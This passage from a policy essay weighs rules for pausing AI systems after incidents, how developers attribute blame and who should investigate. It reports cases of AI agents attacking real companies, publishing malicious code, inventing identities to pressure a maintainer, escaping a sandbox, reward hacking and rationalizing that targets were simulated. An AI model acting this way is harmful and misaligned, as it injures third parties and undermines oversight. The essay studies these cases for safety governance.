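The harder problem is that a developer seldom needs to lie to get a shorter pause. A serious incident usually has several contributing causes, and the developer can emphasize the one that leads to the shortest pause, or investigate that one first and stop there. In the invented case of the deleted backups, a developer that truthfully blamed the access token, and never checked whether the model tended to remove obstacles, would not be fined for false statements.

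### What the other rules reward

If the pause were the same whether an incident was blamed on the model or on something else, the developer would gain nothing by choosing one finding over the other. It would still have other ways to save money.

Under a resume-after-fix rule, the smallest repair that passes the test costs the developer least. In the invented case, adding a confirmation step might take an afternoon and retraining the model several weeks, and both could pass the same replay. The developer therefore gains by describing the failure narrowly, as "the agent deleted backups without asking" instead of "the agent overrides safeguards". OpenAI's repair of a single service on 5 July 2026 was also narrow, but haste and poor communication explain that at least as well as money does.

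A rule that requires a pause until an incident is explained makes a slow investigation expensive. If the pause cost $10 million a week, the eight weeks that Anthropic and METR initially set aside for their investigation would cost $80 million, while an explanation found in one week would cost $10 million. Investigating further could also reveal a second problem that takes longer to explain.

An automatic pause begins whatever the cause, but somebody has to notice the event that triggers it. If a better monitor detects three more incidents in a year and each leads to a week's pause, the monitor costs the developer $30 million. The developer would save money by monitoring less, reporting late or classifying doubtful alerts as false. People can also wrongly dismiss alerts without any bad intent. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments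 as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that discovery can depend on a developer's willingness to look. The earliest dated from January, and nobody noticed any of them until July. Anthropic contacted the three organizations affected by the first incidents it found, and the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions. Without a voluntary search of old transcripts, the chance of exposure might have been far below one in five. If pauses had been automatic, Anthropic would have been searching for incidents that would force it to shut down.

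### Anthropic's first account

Anthropic began that search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That same day, as soon as it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It identified three incidents the next day and published an account on 30 July. The pause therefore started before Anthropic knew exactly what had happened or why.

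In each incident, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its target, it found a real company with the same name, attacked that instead and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, and later published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

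Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called these events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded, mainly from the models' written reasoning, that they had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and that this was arguably reasonable.

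The account did include some criticism of the models. Anthropic said that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed, and admitted that no sharp line separated the two kinds of failure. But it was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack when it realized the target was real. Anthropic also contrasted its own incidents with OpenAI's, in which models had used an unknown software flaw to escape.

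Press coverage repeated the simplest part of the explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. A month later, on 1 September, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, still gave the misconfiguration as the cause, the day after Anthropic had publicly named two alignment failures.

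### The same model without the misconfiguration

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing. It had run one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

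AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, so nobody could blame a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). AISI's exercise differed from Irregular's, so this is not a controlled comparison. Both also ran Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's generally released models. Still, after 4 August it was hard to argue that an accidentally open connection fully explained Mythos 5's behaviour.

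### What restarted while the analysis continued

On 31 August Anthropic changed its explanation, now describing a failure of operational security and two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. By then Anthropic had restarted much of the work.

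| Activity with unreleased models | Length of pause | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests | Brief | Running again, with real-time blocking and stronger isolation |
| Outside partners' cybersecurity tests | Not stated | Running again, under new rules for partners |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Mostly resumed, with some environments awaiting manual review or better monitoring |

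Anthropic did not announce a pause in customers' use of its released models. It told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that the pauses in training were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Under that approach, training resumes after the fixes are made. The alignment assessment was still under way, and its open questions included whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

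Anthropic restarted tests without knowing whether its models would knowingly attack real companies. Restarting was defensible where Anthropic could rely on barriers. By default, the new rules blocked all outside connections during a test except the one to the model, and partners had to check this before every test. Anthropic also kept some of the riskiest training environments closed.

AISI restarted in a similar order. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of its test design, and resumed most evaluation work in the week of 1 October. AISI published its findings about Mythos 5's alignment three weeks later.

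### The September correction

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

The strongest new evidence came from showing copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from its incident one at a time, without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of these outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognize a real system, but it failed to do so in the middle of a task.

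Anthropic also reran the research model from the point where it had stopped its attack. The model stopped again in only about 5.5% of these reruns. In July Anthropic had taken the stop as a hopeful sign about its newer models, but it now thought the outcome might have been luck.

Anthropic's explanation now included one of its own training decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The other was trained without those tasks and was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs, and which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake that probably contributed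 to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

A further experiment supports this. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same midway checkpoint on more of these alignment tasks. That version showed less biased reasoning, averaging about 2.8 on Anthropic's 10-point scale, against 4.1 for the released model. Someone who had accepted the misconfiguration as the full explanation would have had no reason to run this comparison.

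### Did Anthropic shift the blame or correct itself?

On an unfavourable reading, Anthropic first favoured the explanation that would damage it less. Having only a week to investigate doesn't explain why its early judgment leaned towards blaming the environment, since it could have said that it did not yet know the cause. A careless setup at a supplier worries investors less than a flagship model that rationalizes attacks on strangers, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

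On a favourable reading, Anthropic disclosed quickly, said its account might change, and then changed it. It published the transcript of the most serious incident so that others could check its analysis. Nobody outside the company could have known about the two versions of Mythos 5, so its admission about them is good evidence of candour.

The favourable reading fits September better than July, though outside scrutiny may have played a part even then. A company has less to gain from a convenient account when it expects someone else to read the evidence. By September, AISI's report had already weakened the first explanation, and METR was about to see the transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident while collecting material for METR.

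The correction also caused Anthropic no extra downtime, because none of its restarts depended on what had caused the incident. Under the invented rule, a one-week pause from 23 July would have ended on 30 July, the day of the first account. A six-week pause would have ended on 3 September, three days after Anthropic first named the alignment failures and six days before it published the evidence. The regulator would have had to order a second pause based on Anthropic's own admission, and a company that expected this would have had reason to investigate less thoroughly.

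METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents by early December 2026. If the initial eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November, but the two sides can extend them. Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR, but that doesn't settle how much of it METR can publish. In a different review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. If Anthropic made similar redactions to an incident report, readers would learn what METR concluded about the cause but would have little evidence to judge that conclusion by.

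AISI's investigation is already public. In experiments that recreated its test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked people even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model states in its reasoning that its surroundings are simulated. A developer that followed this advice could not excuse the behaviour by citing the model's stated belief.

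AISI also has an interest in blaming the model, because doing so draws attention away from its own choice to give the agents internet access. AISI (2026) partly avoided this by examining both the model's behavior and its own security. It called its security changes essential because a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and it treated the alignment failures as an additional part of the explanation.

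XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations still disagree about the newer Claude models. Those models behaved better in the simulations, which could reflect improved training or awareness of being tested. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in the first explanation.

### xAI's explanations for Grok

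xAI twice blamed something outside the model for the conduct of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 Grok began to insert claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorized change to the bot's instructions and had got round its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, add checks on changes to them and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

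The explanation was plausible, because an added line of instructions would tend to make the same topic turn up in unrelated conversations. But it raised a question about xAI's controls, since one person, whom xAI did not name, had been able to change a public chatbot's answers.

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI briefly stopped the bot's text replies on X. Four days later it blamed an update in code "upstream" of the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. According to xAI, the update had been active for 16 hours and had restored old instructions for Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment.

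Such experiments are good evidence about what triggered the posts, but they don't rule out the model as a cause, because instructions only have an effect if the model follows them. A model with a stronger disposition against hate speech might have matched a rude tone without praising Hitler. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had made a similar point on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He was describing the model's disposition, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation that leaves the model out.

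The distinction was valuable to xAI because it launched a new model, Grok 4, on the night of 9 July, while the scandal was still in the news. A fault in the surrounding code cast less doubt on the new product than a fault in how xAI trains its models would have. Within days, though, xAI had to change the instructions again, this time to correct Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" posts and gave that name as its answer. When they asked for its opinion on some subjects, it looked up what Musk had said.

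These later failures involved a different model, so they do not prove that the July explanation was wrong. But in both months xAI fixed the instructions, which does not change a model's disposition. To help separate the effects of the two, xAI could easily have given the faulty instructions to several other models and published how many of them produced similar posts.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

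When an incident is blamed on an unauthorized change or a badly worded instruction, the blame can fall on the person who made the change or wrote the instruction. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to such people, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a person near an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had limited control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

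One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had misread the state of the reactor. But a control room indicator light had misled them. It showed only that a valve had received the command to close, and the valve was stuck open.

In a later example, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. They also found that Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing and that the company had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Elish's argument applies even though Vasquez was at fault, because punishing the driver did nothing to correct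 the software.

AI agents put many users in a position like the safety driver's. If the classifier in Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, the software asks the user whether to approve the action. Anthropic thinks this makes it unlikely that a model could carry out a long attack without the user's knowledge. That may be so, but a user who clicks "approve" after hours of routine requests knows very little about what the agent is doing, and the log will still record that the user approved the action.

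In the invented case, the person closest to the incident is the employee who asked the agent to clear out "old copies". If a pause depended on the cause, the developer would gain from calling the deletion a user error, because that might justify not pausing. The employee has no access to the model and no way to show that the model also overrides locks when the instructions are clear.

The idea fits some cases badly. Whoever changed Grok's instructions in May had a lot of control over what it said, and Irregular is a specialist firm with its own investigators. It helps to ask whether the person or company taking the blame could have prevented the behaviour with the information and time they had.

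### When something else really is to blame

Explanations that blame something other than the model are often true, and a rule that treated them all as excuses would discard useful information. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggested that its production instructions and harness can prevent more than 99% of attempts to compromise outside infrastructure. If that is right, leaving them out was a major cause of the break-in, and putting them back is a serious remedy.

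Anthropic's experiments also show how strongly the setup affects a model. When Mythos 5 was given one line plainly stating that a host was on the public internet, it never uploaded its package by the original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. It stopped 90% of the time when reminded which systems were in scope immediately before its next action, and never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic now asks testing partners to write boundaries as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. It also asks them to confirm that every exercise can be solved.

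Even with these results, the model is still part of the explanation. The effect of the scope reminder fell from 90% to 40% when it came only three turns earlier, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the incident. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction has a similar limit, since it would still leave about seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. There might be fewer, because agents drew one another in, but a single capable agent could be enough.

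Other parties can also gain by blaming the model. A testing company that left a network connection open would rather have the incident blamed on misalignment. A customer who gave an agent too much access has a better claim for compensation if the agent was defective. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a refund, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

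A regulator would also be making a mistake if it doubted only explanations that blame something other than the model. The developer might then find it easiest to accept that the model was at fault, and the supplier's misconfigured network might still be open when the next customer used it. In the invented example, customers would also lose five more weeks of service, with no gain in safety if the model was sound. The regulator should be willing to accept an environmental cause, but should ask for evidence that the model behaves acceptably in other environments before treating that cause as the whole explanation.

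### What lawsuits do to candour

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. By then OpenAI had published long accounts of the incident, in which it admitted that its current monitoring was not running. A plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it, so lawyers may now advise other developers to publish less.

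American evidence law protects repairs more than the investigations behind them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Federal courts have generally not extended that protection to the investigation that led to the repair. A developer therefore takes less legal risk in fixing its sandbox than in writing down why it failed. Companies often respond by running investigations through their lawyers, which can keep the results confidential.

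The explanation that shortens a pause may hurt the developer in court. A developer that wants a short pause would rather blame a misconfigured sandbox than the model. In a negligence case, that may be the most damaging admission, because securing the sandbox was the developer's job. The better defence there is that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour. OpenAI described the break-in as a rare and unexpected combination of events, which it may sincerely believe, but which would also help a defendant accused of ignoring a foreseeable danger.

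That defence gets weaker with each disclosure, because a developer that describes an incident candidly makes the next one easier to foresee, both for itself and for its competitors. After OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts in July, the law firm Lowenstein told its clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

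Lawsuits can also expose a false attribution. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages and make its employees testify under oath, powers that METR did not have at OpenAI. A likely lawsuit therefore raises q in the earlier calculation. But a case can take years, while a pause usually lasts weeks.

Experience in medicine suggests that being open about errors need not lead to more claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and that lawsuits fell too. Claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. Individual patients also have more reason than a state attorney general to accept an apology and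 a payment.

US federal law bars the parties in a civil suit for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on aviation accidents as evidence, although they can use the underlying facts. The board can therefore name a probable cause without deciding who pays. No American law gives the same protection to reports on AI incidents, which for now are usually written by the developer.

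## Which pause rule does best once costs and incentives are counted?

Waiting for an explanation is worth the cost only if the explanation is likely to arrive and likely to prevent serious harm. A simple calculation shows how these two conditions trade off. Its numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. The developer can restart now, with a fix that nobody can fully explain, or wait W weeks for investigators to look for the cause. Waiting pays when

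$$s\,(q_1-q_2)\,\lambda H T > C W$$

Here s is the chance that the investigation succeeds in that time. The danger remains after an unexplained fix with probability q₁ and after an explained fix with probability q₂. If it remains, the incident repeats λ times a week on average, and each repeat causes harm H. T is the number of weeks the model will be in use afterwards, and C is the weekly cost of the pause.

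Suppose q₁ is 0.3, q₂ is 0.05, λ is 0.01, H is $1 billion, T is 50 weeks, C is $10 million and W is four weeks. A surviving danger would cause half an incident on average, or $500 million of harm. An explanation lowers the chance that the danger survives by 25 percentage points, so it is worth $125 million. The wait costs $40 million, so it is worthwhile only if s is above 40/125, or 0.32. If each repeat did ten times as much harm, the threshold would fall to 0.032.

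| Change to the example | Value of an explanation | Chance of success needed to justify four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $125 million | 32% |
| Each repeat does $10 billion of harm | $1.25 billion | 3.2% |
| An explained fix still leaves a 20% chance of danger | $50 million | 80% |
| Barriers prevent 90% of the harm from each repeat | $12.5 million | Even certain success is not enough |

The 20% case may be the most realistic for AI at present, since engineers can't yet use an explanation to calculate how a model will behave in other situations. The last row shows the economic argument for containment, because an explanation prevents much less additional harm once good barriers are in place.

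### How long to wait

A stop-until-explained rule has no fixed W. If investigators have a 2% chance of finding the cause each week, on average the wait lasts 50 weeks and costs $500 million. Restarting at once carries $150 million of expected harm (0.3 times $500 million), so the open-ended wait is much worse, even before counting the $25 million of expected harm that remains after an explained fix.

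If each repeat does ten times as much harm, the answer reverses. Restarting at once then leads to $1.5 billion of expected harm, while waiting costs $500 million and leaves $250 million of expected harm. Stop-until-explained can therefore beat an immediate restart for a very dangerous model if the chance of finding the cause stays at 2% a week. It often won't, because investigators follow their best leads first and some causes may be impossible to find.

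A regulator can allow for this by considering each week separately. In the original example, another week costs $10 million and offers some chance of gaining $125 million, so it is worth waiting only while that chance is above 8%. If the chance is 20% in the first week and halves every week after that, waiting is worthwhile for two weeks. With ten times the harm, the cutoff is 0.8% and waiting is worthwhile for five weeks. This is a reason to set a deadline, and to set a later one for more serious incidents.

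However, s depends on how hard the developer tries. A developer that assigns two people to the inquiry and keeps the logs to itself makes success unlikely, and can then argue that waiting is pointless. So either someone other than the developer has to estimate s, or the rule has to set the deadline without an estimate.

### What the calculation leaves out

Judging pause rules by their average loss means accepting a small chance of an irreversible disaster if the average is low enough, even though money can't repair some kinds of harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

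If such an attack would cost $200 billion, and a surviving danger has a one in 10,000 chance of causing one each week, then an explanation is worth $250 million and a four-week wait is worth its cost when s is above 16%. But this result depends almost entirely on the weekly chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. If that chance were one in a million, waiting would never be worth its cost. For harm on this scale, a regulator would do better to decide first how much risk is tolerable, then compare costs only among the options that meet that limit.

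The calculation also leaves out rivals who do not pause. Customers who leave during a pause may never come back, and the model they switch to may be no safer. A developer that pauses training can also fall behind its rivals. Anthropic recently delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its CEO, Amodei, called this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose that delay without an incident, which makes it harder to argue that a four-week pause after a serious one would be ruinous.

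The cost of a pause also varies greatly with the activity being paused. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Losing three days of training costs far less than withdrawing a product. If a pause costs $1 million a week instead of $10 million, the threshold for s in the original example falls from 32% to 3.2%.

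But a pause can also block defensive uses, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, and this raises the threshold. If the flaws left unpatched during a pause did $5 million of damage a week, the threshold would rise from 32% to 48%. The calculation also assumes that the developer keeps the model running after a repeat incident. If the developer would permanently withdraw the model after the first repeat, the threshold is about 41%.

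The most important consideration in choosing a rule is that the developer pays for the pause while other people suffer most of the harm. A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm would value an explanation at $12.5 million and would never wait four weeks for one, even if it were certain to get it. An honest, careful company can reach that decision by counting only its own costs.

Liability can narrow the gap. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that AI companies that fail to take reasonable care should be responsible for harm in proportion to their fault, even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Dividing responsibility by fault would make the cause matter in court even if the pause rule ignored it, so developers would still have a reason to blame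 someone else.

### Stopping before anyone knows why

Stock exchanges halt trading during a crash without first finding its cause. American exchanges introduced these market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The halts took effect four times in March 2020, without anyone first having to determine whether the pandemic, a dispute over oil prices or faulty software was driving prices down.

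An exchange can do this easily because it measures the trigger itself and the halt is short. Trading restarts after a set time, without any test. That suits a market, where the halt is meant to give people time to think, but waiting 15 minutes doesn't remove a dangerous behavior from a model.

Automatic triggers can also change people's behavior just before the triggers take effect. In January 2016, China introduced a system that halted trading briefly when prices fell 5% and for the rest of the day when they fell 7%. Many observers thought that investors sold faster as prices approached these limits because they feared being unable to sell later. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days, two of which had ended early. An AI developer can't rush to act before an automatic pause in quite the same way, but it can avoid triggering one by making its monitor less sensitive or classifying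 an alert as minor.

Regulators can limit this by accepting triggers from outside the company. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A rule that let only the developer's own alarm trigger a pause would miss many of these incidents. A credible report from a customer or a hacked company should also be able to trigger one.

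The earlier numbers also show why automatic pauses should be for serious events. In the example, an unfixed danger that is certainly present does $10 million of expected harm a week, the same as a week's pause costs. If staff are unsure whether the danger is real, the pause costs more than it saves. With ten times the harm, the pause saves more than it costs whenever the chance of real danger is above 10%. The chance of a repeat is also often much higher in the first hours, when agents may still be inside somebody's network. Half a day's pause costs only about $700,000 in the example, so a short stop for a serious alert can be worthwhile even if most such alerts are false.

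O'Brien and colleagues would use automatic triggers where a failure could spread quickly or where a company has to show that it will keep a promise. They would also let people impose restrictions manually, because monitors and preset limits miss things. The two approaches work well together if staff can always start a pause themselves but need evidence to cancel an automatic one.

### What should end the pause

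After the first day or so, the developer has to pass a test, and a single test for every incident would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. The regulator could base the test's strictness on the worst harm a repeat of the incident could plausibly cause. For a chatbot that flatters its users, returning to the previous version and checking that the flattery is gone should be enough. An agent that can delete customers' files should also pass tests that someone outside the company chose. For a model that has attacked real companies, the developer should have to identify the main contributing causes and predict how the model will behave in new situations, or else show that barriers would prevent the harm.

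To judge how bad a repeat could be, a regulator needs reports of near misses as well as actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect them, but that AI has no widely used system for doing so.

Scaling the pause to an incident's severity also gives the developer a reason to understate that severity. If serious incidents lead to eight-week pauses and minor ones to one-week pauses, the developer avoids seven weeks of pause by getting a serious incident classed as minor, much as it could save $50 million by blaming the environment in the earlier attribution example. But outsiders can usually judge severity sooner than cause, because the logs show what permissions the model had and what it tried to do, while finding the cause may take weeks of experiments.

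#### Assuming that the model contributed

A regulator could also presume that the model contributed to an incident until the developer shows otherwise. Naming a misconfigured network as the cause would then no longer shorten the pause. The developer would have to repair the network, test the same model in environments with other faults, such as unclear boundaries or a broken task, and show that it stays within its permitted bounds.

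Under this rule, before Anthropic could treat the misconfiguration as the main explanation in July 2026, it would have had to look for the kind of evidence that AISI reported five days later.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong, and customers will then lose service for no benefit. In the example, an extra week spent clearing a sound model costs $10 million. Some developers may be unable to clear their models because a supplier won't release its logs or the test environment no longer exists. The regulator should be able to order the supplier to hand over the logs. It should also treat the presumption as a reason to keep testing, and should not use it to decide who was legally at fault.

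#### A deadline and a substitute

If investigators have not found the cause by a deadline, the regulator could accept stronger containment instead of an explanation, as American regulators did with the 787's batteries. The deadline prevents an endless pause. It also removes some of the pressure to invent a cause, because the developer can admit that the cause is unknown and still restart.

Barriers make an agent less useful by limiting its tools. Suppose they cost $2 million a week in lost usefulness and prevent 90% of the harm. Over 50 weeks they cost $100 million and reduce the expected harm after an unexplained fix from $150 million to $15 million, so they are worth having, though not by a wide margin. The weekly cost also gives the developer a reason to keep investigating after the restart, because finding the cause and showing that the barriers can safely be removed saves $2 million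 for every week that remains.

If the barriers place no burden on the developer, it could wait for the deadline and drop the investigation. The rule should therefore require the investigation to continue after the restart, and should extend the deadline if the developer has withheld records. Where no adequate barrier exists, as may be true of an agent that needs the internet to do its job, the rule should require the developer to keep the model offline or replace it.

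### Who should investigate

In aviation, the airline usually operates the aircraft, a regulator decides whether it may fly, and an independent board investigates the cause of any crash. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, treats this separation as essential. Without it, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicize them.

The American board, the National Transportation Safety Board, has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can go to the accident site, read flight and maintenance records and interview staff. It lets the manufacturer's engineers take part in the investigation, because they know the aircraft best, but keeps lawyers and insurers out. Its safety recommendations are not binding. The Federal Aviation Administration must reply to those addressed to it but can refuse to follow them.

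The separation matters because a regulator may have approved the design that failed. It also means that investigators don't decide how soon customers get their service back, so they face less pressure to name a cause quickly and can continue after the restart, as the board did with the 787.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases lack the specialist investigators behind aviation's records and depend mostly on what journalists and companies make public. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to conduct their own investigations, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement for them to report the results.

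*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency that could obtain all the information it needs for a root-cause analysis and require a developer to change its security and safety measures. Binding orders would avoid the delay caused by recommendations that nobody has to follow. But the agency would combine investigation and regulation, which aviation keeps separate, and it might be slow to find that a safeguard it had ordered had failed.

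The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American panel of government officials and industry experts, shows what independent investigators can add. It examined how Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email in 2023. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the key probably leaked, but the board reported in 2024 that the company had no evidence for it and had corrected its public account only after repeated questions. The board learned this without the power to compel testimony. It also had no protection from politics, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill in November 2026 to create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents.

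A board for AI would need the activity logs, system documentation and tool information that Ezell and colleagues say developers should keep for investigators. It would also need to run the paused model, which METR could not do after the Hugging Face break-in. If access to the model raised the chance of finding the cause within four weeks from 20% to 50%, that access would be worth $37.5 million in the example (0.3 times $125 million), and a four-week wait would become worth its cost.

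Investigators who arrive after an incident also lose time learning how the company works. In his September essay, Amodei proposes permanently embedding outside evaluators in each frontier company, with access much like an employee's. They would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The American nuclear regulator did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident, when it stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant.

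Anthropic has committed to this arrangement and begun working with embedded evaluators. The idea already had wider support by then, because an accord between the White House and six AI companies had encouraged similar steps. But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the evaluators become inconvenient. Evaluators who have worked beside the same people for years may also find it harder to blame them. An outside board that comes in only after serious incidents would be a useful check on both problems.

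### Protecting developers that report early

None of these rules works if the developer hides the incident. Suppose a pause costs the developer $10 million a week, disclosing an incident leads to a one-week pause, and outsiders discover one in five hidden incidents. A developer that cared only about money would disclose if the pause for a hidden incident were longer than five weeks, because a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million is an average loss of $10 million. Adding a fine of more than $40 million to the one-week pause would have the same effect without interrupting customers' service for longer.

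Aviation also rewards people for reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't punish an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing the reports.

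A similar rule for AI could waive fines for a developer that reports an incident within, say, three days of discovering it and preserves the evidence. The rule should not waive the pause, because reporting an incident does not make the model safer, and it should not take away injured people's right to compensation. *Beyond Training* cites a proposal to bring aviation's separation of reporting from liability into the EU AI Act. This separation can protect what a company tells investigators without hiding the underlying facts from a court.

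Old incidents need separate treatment. A developer that searches last year's transcripts may find an attack by a model it has since retired. Automatically pausing its current models would punish it for searching, so the regulator could first ask it to check whether those models behave the same way. If they do, the usual pause should follow.

### From coordinated pausing to coordinated pacing

The main proposals of 2023 already had many of these elements. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their process from computer security, with stages for preparing, monitoring, restricting the model and recovering. They put root-cause analysis in the recovery stage, along with repairing the model and restoring service. In one of their hypothetical cases, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the safeguards of a commercial one. The company withdraws its model, trains new detection systems, tests the repair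 and then restores service, perhaps after outsiders have certified the results. This is a resume-after-fix rule, but their list of possible measures also includes a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves the model's return.

Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many customers could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected later pauses to be more expensive, and worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that other products relied on. They proposed arranging fallbacks in advance, such as a less capable model or a human operator for customers whose work affects safety. A good fallback lowers C in the calculation above, which makes a longer investigation easier to justify.

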